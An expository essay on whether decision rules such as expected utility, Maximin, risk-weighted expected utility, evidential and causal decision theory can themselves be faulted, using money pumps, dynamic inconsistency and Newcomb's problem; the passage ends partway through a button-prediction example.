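# Can a decision theory itself be criticised?

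## Beliefs, preferences, acts and the rule that joins them

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it is uncertain what each available act would bring about. Philosophers, economists and psychologists have developed many rival decision theories in a narrower sense, meaning rules that take a decision problem and an agent's attitudes and return the set of permissible options. Expected utility theory is the best known and most widely used. Its rivals depart from it over risk, over missing or imprecise probabilities, and over acts that are evidence of something they do not cause. These disputes raise the question of what it would mean for such a rule to be wrong. People have familiar ways of criticising beliefs, preferences and acts, but it is less clear how to criticise a rule that only connects them.

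Pettigrew (2023) gives a medical case in *On choosing how to choose*. A patient has one of two illnesses, and the doctor cannot tell which. Medicine 1 would cure Illness 1 almost completely and do nothing for Illness 2. Medicine 2 would cure Illness 2 completely and make Illness 1 worse. After hearing the doctor, the patient is 40% confident of Illness 1 and 60% confident of Illness 2. The numbers under the two illnesses show how much the patient values each outcome, on a scale where the patient's present health counts as 3.

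| | Illness 1 (0.4) | Illness 2 (0.6) | Expected utility | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine 1 | 9 | 3 | 5.4 | 3 |
| Medicine 2 | 0 | 10 | 6 | 0 |

Expected utility theory multiplies each value by the patient's confidence in the corresponding illness and adds the results. Medicine 1 comes to 0.4 × 9 + 0.6 × 3 = 5.4 and Medicine 2 to 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 10 = 6, so the patient should take Medicine 2. Under Maximin, a rule that goes back to the statistician Abraham Wald, the patient should choose the option whose worst outcome is best. The worst outcome is 3 for Medicine 1 and 0 for Medicine 2, so the patient should take Medicine 1. Two patients could have the same confidence in each illness and assign the same values to the outcomes, yet choose different medicines because they follow different rules. The rule is therefore a fourth element, alongside belief, preference and act.

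On one common view there is no such fourth element. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, the standard view is that an agent's beliefs and desires completely determine what she chooses, though this is disputed. But beliefs and desires can determine a choice only through some function that maps them to it, and the medical case supplies two such functions. A defender of the view might answer that the Maximin patient is simply more cautious, and that caution is another attitude. Pettigrew leaves room for this, since on his definition a decision theory may take attitudes to risk as input alongside degrees of belief. That still leaves open whether a rule of rational choice should give that attitude any weight.

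### The terms

A decision problem consists of options and states of the world, and exactly one of the states is actual. In Pettigrew's other example, someone chooses whether to wear a raincoat, and the states are rain and no rain. If it rains, wearing the coat might be worth 3 and not wearing it −1.

A credence is a degree of belief, given as a number from 0 to 1. In the standard picture, an agent's credences in the states add up to 1. A utility is a number for how much the agent values an outcome. Only the relative sizes of the gaps between utilities matter, so the zero point and the unit can be chosen freely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with someone who likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam, and who is indifferent between a holiday in Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is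 1, Bangkok is 3/4. If they are 1 and 5, Bangkok is 4. Both scales represent this person's preferences equally well.

With A for an act, S for a state, P for credence and u for utility, expected utility in its simplest form is

EU(A) = Σ P(S) × u(A, S)

where the sum runs over all the states. An act is permissible when no alternative has a higher total.

This formula misfires when acts influence the states. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort if he will pass and wasted effort if he will fail, and who therefore does not study. With one fixed credence in passing, the formula bears him out. His mistake is to forget that studying makes passing more likely. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey's remedy, in a book of 1965, was to weight each outcome by the probability of the state given the act:

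EDT: V(A) = Σ P(S | A) × u(A, S), where P(S | A) = P(S & A) / P(A)

Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the rule of choosing an act with the highest V. Jeffrey read V as news value, meaning how welcome it would be to learn that one will perform the act.

However, a conditional probability measures evidence, and one event can be evidence for another without influencing it. If a coin of unknown bias lands heads, that is some reason to expect heads on the next toss, though the first toss does not affect the second. Causal decision theory (CDT) is the rule of choosing the act whose causal effects have the highest expected utility, holding fixed what the act cannot influence. David Lewis's 1981 formulation, one of several, replaces ordinary states with what he called dependency hypotheses, written K here. Each K is a complete account of how the things the agent cares about do and do not depend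 causally on her present acts.

CDT: U(A) = Σ P(K) × u(A, K)

The weights P(K) are the same for every act. Each K is a hypothesis about how outcomes depend on acts. One such hypothesis is that the student would pass if he studied and fail if he didn't, and the value of studying comes from his credence in that hypothesis.

EDT and CDT agree about the student but disagree about smokers in the smoking lesion problem, a running example in Sjölander's (2026) *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*. In many versions, a genetic lesion inclines people to smoke and separately raises their risk of cancer, but smoking itself does not cause cancer. Suppose smoking is worth 10 and cancer −100, and an agent's credence in cancer is 0.3 given that she smokes, 0.1 given that she abstains, and 0.2 overall. EDT uses the conditional credences, so smoking has an expected value of 10 − 30 = −20 and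 abstaining has −10, and she should abstain. CDT uses 0.2 for both acts, so smoking has an expected value of 10 − 20 = −10 and abstaining has −20, and she should smoke. The case has act-state dependence, meaning that learning her act changes the probability of the state she is in.

### How people fault beliefs, preferences and acts

A belief can be false or unsupported. If the patient's blood test clearly indicated Illness 1, a credence of 0.4 in that illness would be a mistake, and Medicine 2 would be a poor choice because of that mistake, not because of a fault in expected utility theory. Credences can also be inconsistent with one another, as when someone is 60% confident of rain and 60% confident of no rain.

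Preferences are harder to fault. Hume, in *A Treatise of Human Nature*, held that a desire represents nothing and so cannot be true or false. He thought a desire was contrary to reason only when it rested on a mistaken belief about what exists or about which means will achieve an end. Philosophers have since offered replies, but expected utility theory stays close to Hume's view. As Thoma points out in *Decision Theory*, it doesn't restrict the specific content of an agent's ends and only rules out certain combinations of preferences. The standard example is a cycle, in which someone prefers B to A, C to B, and A to C. Starting with B, she pays a little to swap it for C, then a little more to swap C for A. She ends up with A and less money, when she could have had A for nothing.

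Even this modest charge of incoherence depends on how the outcomes are described. The agent might insist that A-instead-of-B and A-instead-of-C are different outcomes, and so deny that her preferences form a cycle. Thoma reports that the philosopher John Broome would treat two outcomes as distinct only where it is not irrational to prefer one to the other. That blocks this defence, but it requires a judgement about which preferences are reasonable.

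Acts can be criticised for doing harm, for turning out badly, or for being foolish from the agent's own point of view, and these criticisms are distinct. If the patient takes Medicine 2 and the illness was Illness 1, the act has turned out badly, but it may have been sensible given what the patient knew. Decision theorists are concerned with foolish acts, meaning those that do not fit the beliefs and desires behind them. A decision theory is an attempt to specify what this fit consists in.

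An agent can also go wrong in setting up the problem. Buchak (2009), in *Decision Theory and Rationality*, a review of José Luis Bermúdez's book of that name, recalls an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman about a disease that threatens 600 people. When the certain option is described as saving 200 people, most people prefer it to a 1/3 chance of saving everyone. When the same option is described as losing 400 lives, most prefer the gamble. Anyone who switches has made a mistake before applying a rule. Buchak suggests that formulating a problem badly, or failing to notice an available option, may call for a different criticism from decision-theoretic irrationality.

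### Claim, disposition and advice

The name of a theory such as CDT can stand for the claim that an act is rational exactly when it has the best expected causal effects. This claim is true or false, and people can conform to it without having heard of it. The name can also stand for a disposition, which is an agent's settled tendency to choose such acts. A disposition has causes and effects and may benefit or harm the agent, but it is not true or false. Finally, the name can stand for the advice to work out the causal effects of your options and take the best one. This advice can be hard to follow, and trying to follow it can do damage.

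An accurate criticism of one of these may not apply to the others. Thoma observes that expected utility theory could be a good standard for judging choices but a bad guide to making them, if most people are poor at working out expected utilities and do better with simple rules of thumb. That would be an objection only to the theory's use as advice. The disposition that it is rational to cultivate can also differ from the act that a theory calls rational. In Newcomb's problem, a reliable predictor has put a million dollars in an opaque box only if it predicted that the agent would leave a visible thousand dollars alone. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a causal decision theorist may grant that it is rational to cultivate a disposition to leave the thousand, since the predictor will respond to the disposition, and still hold that leaving it is irrational when the agent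 comes to choose.

Bermúdez would resist separating a decision theory's role as advice from its role as a standard. As Buchak reports the argument, he holds that people should bring their judgements into line with a decision theory only because they deliberate from those judgements. A theory that cannot guide deliberation would then have no authority as a standard, and any objection that defeated it as advice would also defeat it as a standard. Buchak finds this hard to square with the rest of his book, where assessing an agent includes assessing how she framed her problem, even though, by his own account, no decision theory can help her deliberate about that. So a theory may properly assess something on which it cannot offer guidance. Her reply shows that an argument from one role to the other needs a further premise, but it leaves open that some objections defeat the theory in both.

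### What has to stay fixed

To test whether a decision rule is itself at fault, we hold fixed the agent's beliefs, her preferences and the acts open to her, and ask whether anything is still wrong with the rule. For the patient who takes Medicine 1, we accept the probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6 and all four utilities, and ask whether anything is wrong with choosing by the worst case.

The test assumes that a patient's beliefs and preferences can stay fixed while the decision rule varies, which is not obvious. Someone who sees only that the patient chose Medicine 1 cannot tell whether the patient followed Maximin or maximised expected utility with a different credence. Let p be the credence in Illness 1. Medicine 1 then has expected utility 9p + 3(1 − p) = 3 + 6p, and Medicine 2 has 10(1 − p) = 10 − 10p, so Medicine 1 has the higher expected utility whenever p is above 7/16, or about 0.44. A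 patient who maximises expected utility and is 45% confident of Illness 1 would therefore choose Medicine 1, as would a patient who follows Maximin and is 40% or even 1% confident of it.

Whether there is a fact about which of these patients one is looking at depends on what utilities and credences are. Thoma distinguishes realists from constructivists. Realists take utilities and credences to be psychological quantities, such as strength of desire and degree of belief, while constructivists take them to be a convenient summary of preferences that satisfy certain axioms. For a realist, the two patients differ in what they believe, whatever they choose, and one can examine the rule separately. For a constructivist, someone whose preferences break the axioms has no utility function whose expectation she could maximise.

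Maximin violates the statistician Leonard Savage's Sure Thing Principle, on which a preference between two acts should not depend on states where both have the same outcome. Suppose one bet pays £1 on heads, another pays £2 on heads, and both pay nothing on tails. The worst case is nothing either way, so Maximin ranks them equally. If both instead pay £5 on tails, the worst cases become £1 and £2, and Maximin favours the second bet, though both bets changed in the same way. A constructivist would treat this as incoherence in the agent's preferences, so the criticism would apply to those preferences and not to the rule. The rule itself is at fault only on something like the realist reading. Pettigrew's medical case assumes that reading, since its numbers are set before anyone applies a rule to them.

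### Three ways of judging a theory

Pettigrew distinguishes three ways to choose between decision theories: by their verdicts on particular cases, by the general principles they satisfy, and by their results. The economist Maurice Allais gave the most famous argument of the first kind in 1953. An organiser draws one of a hundred tickets, and the lotteries pay as follows.

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–34 | Tickets 35–100 |
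|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | $0 | $2,500 | $2,400 |
| L2 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $2,400 |
| L3 | $0 | $2,500 | $0 |
| L4 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $0 |

Many people prefer L2 to L1, because L2 is certain, and L3 to L4, because they risk getting nothing either way. No assignment of utilities allows both preferences, because the first requires 0.34 u($2,400) to be greater than 0.33 u($2,500) + 0.01 u($0), and the second requires it to be smaller. Anyone who finds both preferences reasonable together has a reason to think expected utility theory is too strict.

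A defender of the theory can reply by appealing to the Independence axiom, a close relative of the Sure Thing Principle, which requires that a preference between two lotteries ignore whatever they have in common. L1 and L2 pay the same as each other on tickets 35–100, and so do L3 and L4. If those tickets are ignored, the two choices are identical. This reply is good only for people who feel more sure of Independence than of the Allais preferences. Pettigrew thinks that appeals to intuition, whether about cases or principles, tend to end in this kind of stalemate, sometimes between one person's own intuitions.

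He hopes to find common ground in results. If people adopt a decision theory to get as much of what they want as they can, they can ask how well each theory serves that purpose. But it is hard to say what counts as serving it well. Sjölander complains that authors often call one decision theory better than another without defining good performance. His own measure is based on imposing a theory on a whole population, for instance through education or policy. This measure is clear, but it evaluates a disposition, so someone who defends CDT or EDT as a claim about rational acts can accept the figures without giving up the claim.

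Pettigrew raises a different difficulty. A theory that does badly in one situation may make up for it in another, and decision theories disagree precisely about how to weigh one against the other. In his classic examples of judging by results, one set of choices leaves the agent worse off than another available set whatever the world is like, so within the example at least, no good state can make up for a bad one.

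## A sure loss from two bets: dynamic inconsistency

Pettigrew (2025) gives one such example with only two bets in *Choosing from a point of view*, a lecture that draws on joint work with Catrin Campbell-Moore and Jason Konek. In the example, Paolini is about to play a tennis match. A bookmaker offers a bettor a £1 bet that pays £3 if Paolini wins. Afterwards, a bookmaker offers her another £1 bet that pays £3 if Paolini loses. The table shows her net gain in pounds. We assume for now that each pound is worth one unit of utility to her.

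| | Paolini wins | Paolini loses |
|---|---|---|
| First bet | 2 | −1 |
| Second bet | −1 | 2 |
| Both bets | 1 | 1 |
| Neither bet | 0 | 0 |

If the bettor follows Maximin, she compares the worst outcomes of her options. The first bet could lose her £1 and declining it costs nothing, so she declines. She declines the second bet for the same reason and ends with £0, although accepting both would have left her £1 better off whoever won. This is a sure loss, or Dutch book, which is a set of choices, each consistent with the agent's rule, that together leave her worse off in every state than another available set. The loss here is the £1 she could have gained, since she pays nothing.

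Maximin never permits an option that is worse than another in every state, because that option's worst outcome is also worse. The complaint relies on this same standard, so Pettigrew holds that it doesn't beg the question against Maximin. If the four rows of the table were the options in a single decision, Maximin would require the bettor to take both bets. She therefore judges beforehand that accepting both is the best plan, but when each offer comes, she considers it by itself and prefers to decline. Dynamic inconsistency is this pattern of judging one plan best and later preferring to depart from it.

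Expected utility theory doesn't lead to this loss. If the bettor's credence in a Paolini win is p, the first bet has an expected utility of 3p − 1 and the second has 2 − 3p. These always add up to 1, so at least one is positive, and she won't decline both bets. She doesn't need to know that a second offer is coming. Pettigrew adds that every alternative to expected utility theory for handling uncertainty and risk is vulnerable to some sequence of this kind.

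### Risk-weighted expected utility

Maximin ignores probabilities, and one might suspect that this is why it leads to the loss. But the same thing can happen to an agent who uses them. In risk-weighted expected utility theory (REU), which Buchak developed, an agent has credences, utilities and also a risk function r, which determines how much weight she gives to the better outcomes of an option. The function takes a probability and returns a number from 0 to 1, with r(0) = 0 and r(1) = 1. Buchak, in *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, gives a formula that starts by ordering an option's outcomes from worst to best. If their utilities are u₁ ≤ u₂ ≤ … ≤ uₙ and their probabilities are p₁, …, pₙ, then

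REU = u₁ + r(p₂ + … + pₙ)(u₂ − u₁) + r(p₃ + … + pₙ)(u₃ − u₂) + … + r(pₙ)(uₙ − uₙ₋₁)

The agent starts with the value of the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement multiplied by r(p), where p is the probability of getting at least that much. When r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. When r(p) = p², a half chance of an improvement adds only a quarter of its value, so the agent gives more weight to the worse outcomes than under expected utility.

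Suppose the bettor has this risk function, r(p) = p², and thinks the match is even. The worst outcome of the first bet is −1, and she has a 1/2 chance of getting 3 more than that. Since r(1/2) = 0.25, the bet is worth −1 + 0.25 × 3 = −0.25 to her. The second bet has the same value, so she declines both. She would also decline both at any other credence between about 0.42 and 0.58. Outside that range, she accepts the bet she thinks is more likely to win. Her credence of 1/2 may be well supported, and she values money in the ordinary way.

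The story also has no predictor. The bets don't influence the match and aren't evidence about who will win it, so CDT and EDT agree about them.

### Sure losses with other sources

Other agents suffer sure losses too, but their decision rule need not be the cause. An agent who prefers B to A, C to B, and A to C loses money because she has all three preferences at once. Whichever item she holds, she would rather have another, so any rule that lets her pay to trade for what she prefers can lead her back to the item she started with, with less money. The natural fix is to give up one of the preferences.

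The economist Robert Strotz described a different agent in 1955. She values a reward less the longer she must wait for it, but each extra day of delay doesn't reduce its value by the same fraction, as it would under exponential discounting. Suppose she divides a reward's value by one plus the number of days she must wait. Reward A is worth 10 and arrives in twelve days, and reward B is worth 6 and arrives in ten. Today A counts for 10/13, or about 0.77, and B for 6/11, or about 0.55, so she chooses A. On the tenth day B counts for 6 and A for 10/3, so she will pay a small fee to swap A for B. She ends up with B, which she could have chosen at the start without paying the fee. Under exponential discounting, the ratio between the two values would have stayed the same, and she would never have wanted to swap.

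In Strotz's case, the agent's preferences are coherent on each day. Her loss comes from how they change over time, and the rule of choosing what she currently prefers is hardly to blame for that change.

Neither diagnosis fits the tennis bettor, because her preferences among sums of money contain no cycle and don't change between the two offers. Her credence in a Paolini win doesn't change either. If we hold all this fixed and replace Maximin or REU with expected utility theory, the loss disappears. By the test for a fault in the rule, then, both rules appear to be at fault.

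A constructivist about utility would resist this conclusion. Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* uses money pumps to defend each axiom of expected utility theory, including Independence, which the Maximin bettor's preferences between gambles violate. A constructivist can therefore treat her loss as another sign of bad preferences, and only a realist can blame the rule for it.

### Three objections to the example

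The tennis example assumes that utility rises in proportion to money. Frederic Schick objected in 1986 that there may be no commodity for which this holds. Without the assumption, even an expected utility maximiser can pass up the sure pound. Suppose losing £1 is worth −3 to her, gaining £1 is worth 1 and gaining £2 is worth 2. At even odds, each bet has an expected utility of 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 3 = −0.5. If she considers the bets one at a time, she declines both.

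The Maximin bettor would still be £1 richer in every state if she had accepted both bets, so this doesn't excuse her. But it weakens the contrast with expected utility theory, which is safe only when utility is roughly linear in the stakes. For most people, that is close enough to true when the stakes are a few pounds. Schick's objection is much stronger when the stakes are large enough to change someone's life.

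Teddy Seidenfeld's 2004 objection concerns theories that allow a sure loss without requiring it. Some theories let an agent have a range of credences when her evidence doesn't support a single number. A rule called E-Admissibility permits an option if at least one credence in the range makes it best. If the bettor's range for a Paolini win is 0.3 to 0.7, declining the first bet is best at 0.3 and declining the second is best at 0.7. She may therefore decline both, although no single credence in her range supports doing so. She may also accept both. Seidenfeld thinks a loss that is merely permissible is no sign of irrationality.

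The reply does not apply to Maximin, or to REU in the example above, because they require the bettor to decline both bets. Γ-Maximin, another rule for ranges of credences, ranks options by their lowest expected utility anywhere in the range. This is −0.1 for each bet, so the rule also requires her to decline both. The defence is rather weak even for E-Admissibility, because a rule that permitted every option would also never require a loss, and nobody would think that a point in its favour.

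A more radical objection is that no single chooser has done anything wrong. David Christensen argued in the 1990s that a guaranteed loss spread over different selves, or different time-slices of one person, need not be irrational. Brian Hedden has since argued that what it is rational for you to do now depends only on your present mental states. Buchak compares the case to a game between two people. Suppose two friends both follow Maximin, and each is offered one of the tennis bets. Both decline, and between them they forgo £1. That is unfortunate, but each did the best she could given what the other would do, and neither could choose for the other. On the time-slice view, the bettor on Monday and the bettor on Tuesday are like the two friends.

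This answers the charge, but it has considerable drawbacks. It also undermines the arguments from loss against cyclical preferences and against Strotz's agent. A defender of time-slices can still call cyclical preferences irrational, since the agent has them all at once, but needs a reason other than the money they cost her over time. People also make plans for themselves in a way that they can't for strangers, and anyone who thinks this matters to rationality will want a different defence of the bettor.

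### Looking ahead

So far the bettor has treated each offer as if it were the only one she would ever get, but a decision theory need not tell her to do that. The philosopher James Joyce put a similar case to Buchak, about a man called Jacob whose risk function is r(p) = p². One bookmaker will sell Jacob, for 10 cents, a ticket that pays $1 if an event with probability 0.3 happens. A second bookmaker will give him 50 cents if he promises to pay $1 should the same event happen. Taken separately, the ticket is worth 0.3² = 0.09 to Jacob, or 9 cents, and the promise is worth −1 + 0.7² = −0.51, so he would want 51 cents for making it. He therefore turns down each deal by one cent. If he had accepted both, the ticket would have covered the promise and he would have kept 40 cents for certain.

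Buchak (2017), in *Replies to Commentators*, answers that only a myopic Jacob would do this. If he knows that both offers are coming, he can compare four plans. Taking both deals is worth 40 cents, taking neither is worth nothing, and taking either one alone is worth −1 cent. He therefore buys the ticket as the first step of the best plan. Once he has it, making the promise removes a risk instead of adding one, so he would now make it for as little as 9 cents.

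The same reasoning applies to the tennis bettor. With r(p) = p², she values her position at −0.25 if she holds only the first bet and at 1 if she holds both. She would therefore accept the second bet after accepting the first, and if she foresees this, she has good reason to accept the first. Maximin gives the same result, since the second bet would raise her worst outcome from −1 to 1. So the two bets alone are a problem only for a bettor who ignores the second bet or doesn't know it is coming.

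Buchak argues that Jacob isn't irrational by his own standards if he doesn't know about the second offer. Before the first offer, he doesn't know that he could get free money, and once he has declined that offer, he no longer can. So he never knowingly refuses free money. I find no gap in this defence of Jacob, but the rules still differ. In such cases, an expected utility maximiser whose utility is linear in money is safe even if she knows nothing about later offers, while Jacob is safe only if he is well informed.

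Foresight stops the simple pump against cyclical preferences, but it doesn't stop every pump. In the simple pump, an agent who holds B can foresee that if she pays to swap it for C, she will then pay to swap C for A. She is therefore choosing between keeping B and ending up with A and less money. Since she prefers B to A, she keeps B. But *Risk*, a textbook chapter, describes the following pump, which works on an agent with the same preferences even if she foresees everything.

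1. She can take A with a penny deducted, or go on.
2. If she goes on, she can take C, or go on again.
3. If she goes on again, she can take either A or B.

She reasons backwards from the last step, where she would take B because she prefers it to A. At the middle step she would therefore be choosing between C and B, and would take C. So at the first step she is choosing between C and A less a penny, and she takes A less a penny. She could have had A at no cost by going on twice and then taking it.

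Gustafsson and Rabinowicz observe in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (2020) that backward reasoning of this kind usually assumes the agent would still trust her future rationality at points she could reach only by acting irrationally. The three-step pump largely avoids this weakness, because at every step the choice her reasoning recommends ends the sequence.

Rachael Briggs found a comparable problem for REU, which Buchak discusses. This example has the same structure. Rhoda, whose risk function is r(p) = p², can take a million dollars for certain or a gamble with a 10% chance of five million, an 89% chance of one million and a 1% chance of nothing. Getting nothing has a utility of 0 for her, one million has a utility of 1 and five million has a utility of 2. The gamble is then worth 0.99² + 0.1² = 0.9901, so she prefers the certain million. Before she chooses, someone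 offers to tell her whether the outcome lies in the 11% of cases where the two options differ, and adds a bonus worth 0.005.

If Rhoda learns that it does lie there, the gamble gives her a 10/11 chance of five million, worth (10/11)² × 2, or about 1.65, so she would take it. If she learns that it doesn't, both options pay a million. Accepting the offer therefore amounts to taking the gamble with the bonus, which is worth 0.9951. The million is worth 1, so she refuses the offer and takes the million. But if she had accepted the offer and still taken the million, she would have been better off by the bonus in every state. She would like to follow this plan, but she foresees that she would abandon it. An expected utility maximiser with the same utilities would prefer the gamble before and after the news, and would have no reason to refuse the bonus.

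### Keeping to a plan

Rhoda could escape the loss by choosing a plan at the outset and sticking to it. This is called resolute choice. Edward McClennen and Mark Machina, among others, have defended it, and Buchak treats it as one of the defences open to REU. A resolute Rhoda accepts the information and the bonus, then takes the million even if what she learns makes the gamble look better to her. A resolute tennis bettor who knows about both offers will accept them both.

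Resolute choosers reject decision-tree separability, a principle that the pump arguments need. The forum post *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* describes it as the principle that whether an option is rational at some point depends only on what the agent can still reach from there. If resolute Rhoda hears the news about the 11%, she must take an option worth 1 over one that she now values at 1.65, only because she adopted a plan earlier. To someone who accepts separability, she seems to be choosing the worse option for no good reason.

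Briggs and Buchak disagree about whether the loss remains if Rhoda isn't resolute. Briggs argues that the better plan was available to her because she could perform every act in it. Buchak replies that Rhoda could not choose the whole plan at any single time. If we think of Rhoda as a series of time-slices, each slice must treat the later ones' choices as settled, so the plan was never an option for any of them. If she is instead one agent who lasts through time, the plan was an option, but then she can also resolve to carry it out. Buchak sees no good reason to combine the two views in the way the objection requires.

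This is a strong reply to the charge that Rhoda must choose badly, but an expected utility maximiser can avoid the loss without taking a position on what an agent is. Resoluteness also protects agents whom most people would want to criticise. Someone with cyclical preferences can resolve to keep A and refuse every trade, so that she never loses money by trading in a circle. If the possibility of resolute choice answers the charge against REU, it equally answers the argument from loss against cyclical preferences. Resoluteness changes what REU is used to evaluate, too. Rhoda now applies it once, to a policy, and then follows that policy even where she would choose differently by applying REU to the options in front of her.

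### How often such sequences occur

To plan, people need some idea of which decisions are coming, and they are usually uncertain about that. One could therefore reply that the loss in the tennis case is real but doesn't matter much, because the bookmakers will seldom offer just the right pair of bets, and a rule that does badly when they do may do well at other times.

Pettigrew gives an example in which the compensation is large enough. The bettor thinks each player is equally likely to win the match, and she will face one of two sequences of offers, each with probability 1/2. In Sequence A she gets the original offers, first a bet on Paolini winning and then a bet on Paolini losing. In Sequence B both offers are bets on Paolini winning. If she accepts both in Sequence B, she doubles her stake and ends with 4 or −2. If the sequence is independent of the match, there are four states, each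 with probability 1/4.

The table compares some of the plans open to her, under Pettigrew's risk function r(p) = p³ and under the milder r(p) = p².

| Plan | A, wins | A, loses | B, wins | B, loses | Value with p³ | Value with p² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decline every bet | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Accept every bet | 1 | 1 | 4 | −2 | −0.688 | −0.125 |
| Accept the first bet, then only an opposite one | 1 | 1 | 2 | −1 | −0.141 | 0.188 |
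| Accept only the first bet | 2 | −1 | 2 | −1 | −0.625 | −0.250 |

Always accepting has a worst outcome of −2. The bettor has a 3/4 chance of getting at least 3 more than that, and a 1/4 chance of getting a further 3. With r(p) = p³, the plan is therefore worth −2 + 3 × 0.75³ + 3 × 0.25³ = −0.6875. Declining everything is worth 0, and every other plan, including those the table omits, is worth less than 0. She forgoes a sure pound by declining if Sequence A comes up, but by her own standards avoiding the risks of Sequence B is worth it.

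The result depends on how averse to risk she is. With r(p) = p², the best plan is worth 0.1875: accept the first bet, then accept a second only if it is on the opposite result. A bettor with that risk function who looks ahead won't decline every bet or forgo the sure pound in Sequence A.

Whether always declining is best also depends on how likely Sequence A is. With r(p) = p², it is best only if Sequence A's probability is below 1/3. With r(p) = p³, the limit is about 0.58. The appeal to rarity therefore has some substance, since the less often the bettor expects to meet an exploitable sequence, the easier it is for her to justify a rule that would lose money in one.

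It justifies the disposition to choose by REU. But someone who claims that an act is rational exactly when it has the highest REU can't answer a counterexample by pointing out that it is uncommon, because the claim covers every act. They need one of the earlier replies, about time-slices, foresight or plans.

Even as a defence of the disposition, the calculation relies on the bettor's own way of weighing risks. By ordinary expected utility, always accepting is worth (1 + 1 + 4 − 2)/4 = 1, and always declining looks worse. Pettigrew responds to this disagreement by evaluating each theory by its own standards, across all the decisions that its follower might face. REU doesn't always do as well on that test as it does here.

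## Newcomb's problem: whether earning less counts against a theory

The tennis bettor who followed Maximin passed up a pound she could have had whoever won. Critics of CDT make a different complaint. In Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick introduced to philosophers in 1969, followers of CDT never turn down an available extra sum, but they predictably leave with far less money than followers of EDT.

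In *Why Take Both Boxes?*, Spencer and Wells describe an agent facing two boxes. One is transparent and holds $1,000. The other is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take only the opaque box or take both. Yesterday, a predictor that she knows is very reliable forecast her choice. It put the million in the opaque box if it expected her to take only that box, and left the box empty if it expected her to take both. She knows these rules but not the forecast.

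| | Opaque box is full | Opaque box is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

### The two calculations

Suppose that a dollar is always worth one unit of utility to her and that the predictor is right 99% of the time, whichever choice people make. EDT uses the probability of each outcome given the act:

V(one box) = 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = 990,000

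V(both boxes) = 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000

Under EDT she should therefore take one box. CDT uses her credence that the million is already there, which we can call q. Her choice can't affect what the predictor did yesterday, so q is the same in both lines:

U(one box) = 1,000,000q

U(both boxes) = 1,000,000q + 1,000

Taking both boxes comes out $1,000 ahead for every value of q, so under CDT she should take both.

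The theories' recommendations differ even when the predictor is only slightly better than chance. If the predictor's accuracy is a, one box has an evidential value of $1,000,000a, and both boxes have a value of $1,000,000(1 − a) + $1,000. These are equal when a = 0.5005, so an EDT agent takes one box at any accuracy above 50.05%. At 51%, for example, one box has an evidential value of $510,000 and both boxes have a value of $491,000.

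The forum post *The Expected Value Approach to Newcomb's Problem* gives the same threshold and describes taking both boxes as a bet that the predictor is wrong. This misdescribes the causal reasoning. Someone who takes both boxes may fully expect the predictor to be right and the opaque box to be empty. She thinks that if the box is empty, she will get $1,000 but would have got nothing by taking one box.

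Her reasoning resembles that of the student who decided not to study, except that studying affects whether the student passes, while the agent in Newcomb's problem can't influence the contents of the box.

*Success-First Decision Theories* (Greene 2018) quotes a version of the problem by the philosopher James Joyce. On Monday a rich psychologist offers you a thousand-dollar bill. He tells you that the previous Friday he paid a million dollars into your bank account if he predicted that you would refuse the bill. Refusing it now won't change your balance. Defenders of EDT accept this, but they deny that an act's influence is what makes it rational.

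### "Why ain'cha rich?"

One-boxers, who take only the opaque box or think it rational to do so, taunt two-boxers by asking, "If you're so smart, why aren't you rich?" If the predictor is 99% accurate, one-boxers earn $990,000 on average and two-boxers $11,000. Both groups can work this out in advance, so two-boxers can't blame bad luck for earning less, unlike the patient whose sensible medicine turned out to be the wrong one. The argument's remaining premise is a principle that Greene quotes from Christopher Meacham: if we expect the followers of one theory to be generally richer than those of another, we have at least some reason to favour the first theory.

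In *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, a reply from 1981, Lewis defends two-boxers. He argues that they never had a choice about whether to have a million, because there was no million in the room when they chose, and they took all the money that was there. The riches, he writes, "were reserved for the irrational". He takes this point from Allan Gibbard and William Harper, who had argued that a good enough predictor can reward predicted irrationality, and that rational people will then go without the reward.

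Both sides can agree on the figures in the table. It shows what people earn on average when the predictor is 99% accurate, and what the same people would have earned if they had chosen the other way with the same contents in their boxes.

| | Average earnings | Average if they had chosen the other way |
|---|---|---|
| One-boxers | $990,000 | $991,000 |
| Two-boxers | $11,000 | $10,000 |

One-boxers compare the two groups' earnings and find that taking one box goes with an extra $979,000. Two-boxers compare what each person got with what that person could have got, and find that every one-boxer could have got $1,000 more. Joyce defends the two-boxers' comparison because the two groups did not have the same options. Similarly, Spencer and Wells point out that one-boxers nearly always choose in a room containing more than a million dollars, while two-boxers nearly always choose in a room containing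 a thousand. People who choose badly in rich rooms can easily end up with more than people who choose well in poor ones. In Gallow's *Riches and Rationality* (2021), a two-boxer named Chloe concludes from a similar debate that the sign of rationality is how much wealth people create in the long run, not how much they have.

This reply doesn't excuse all low earnings. Spencer and Wells defend two-boxing, but they also describe a problem in which they think CDT's followers are poor because they choose badly. An agent must press a white or a black button, with either hand, and gets whatever is in the box connected to that button. A predictor has put $100 in the box whose button it expects her not to press, and nothing in the other. It predicts correctly for 90% of people who press right-handed, but only 50% of those who press left-handed. Pressing right-handed also earns a $5 bonus. Since her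 choice of hand can't move the money, a follower of CDT presses right-handed and collects the bonus.

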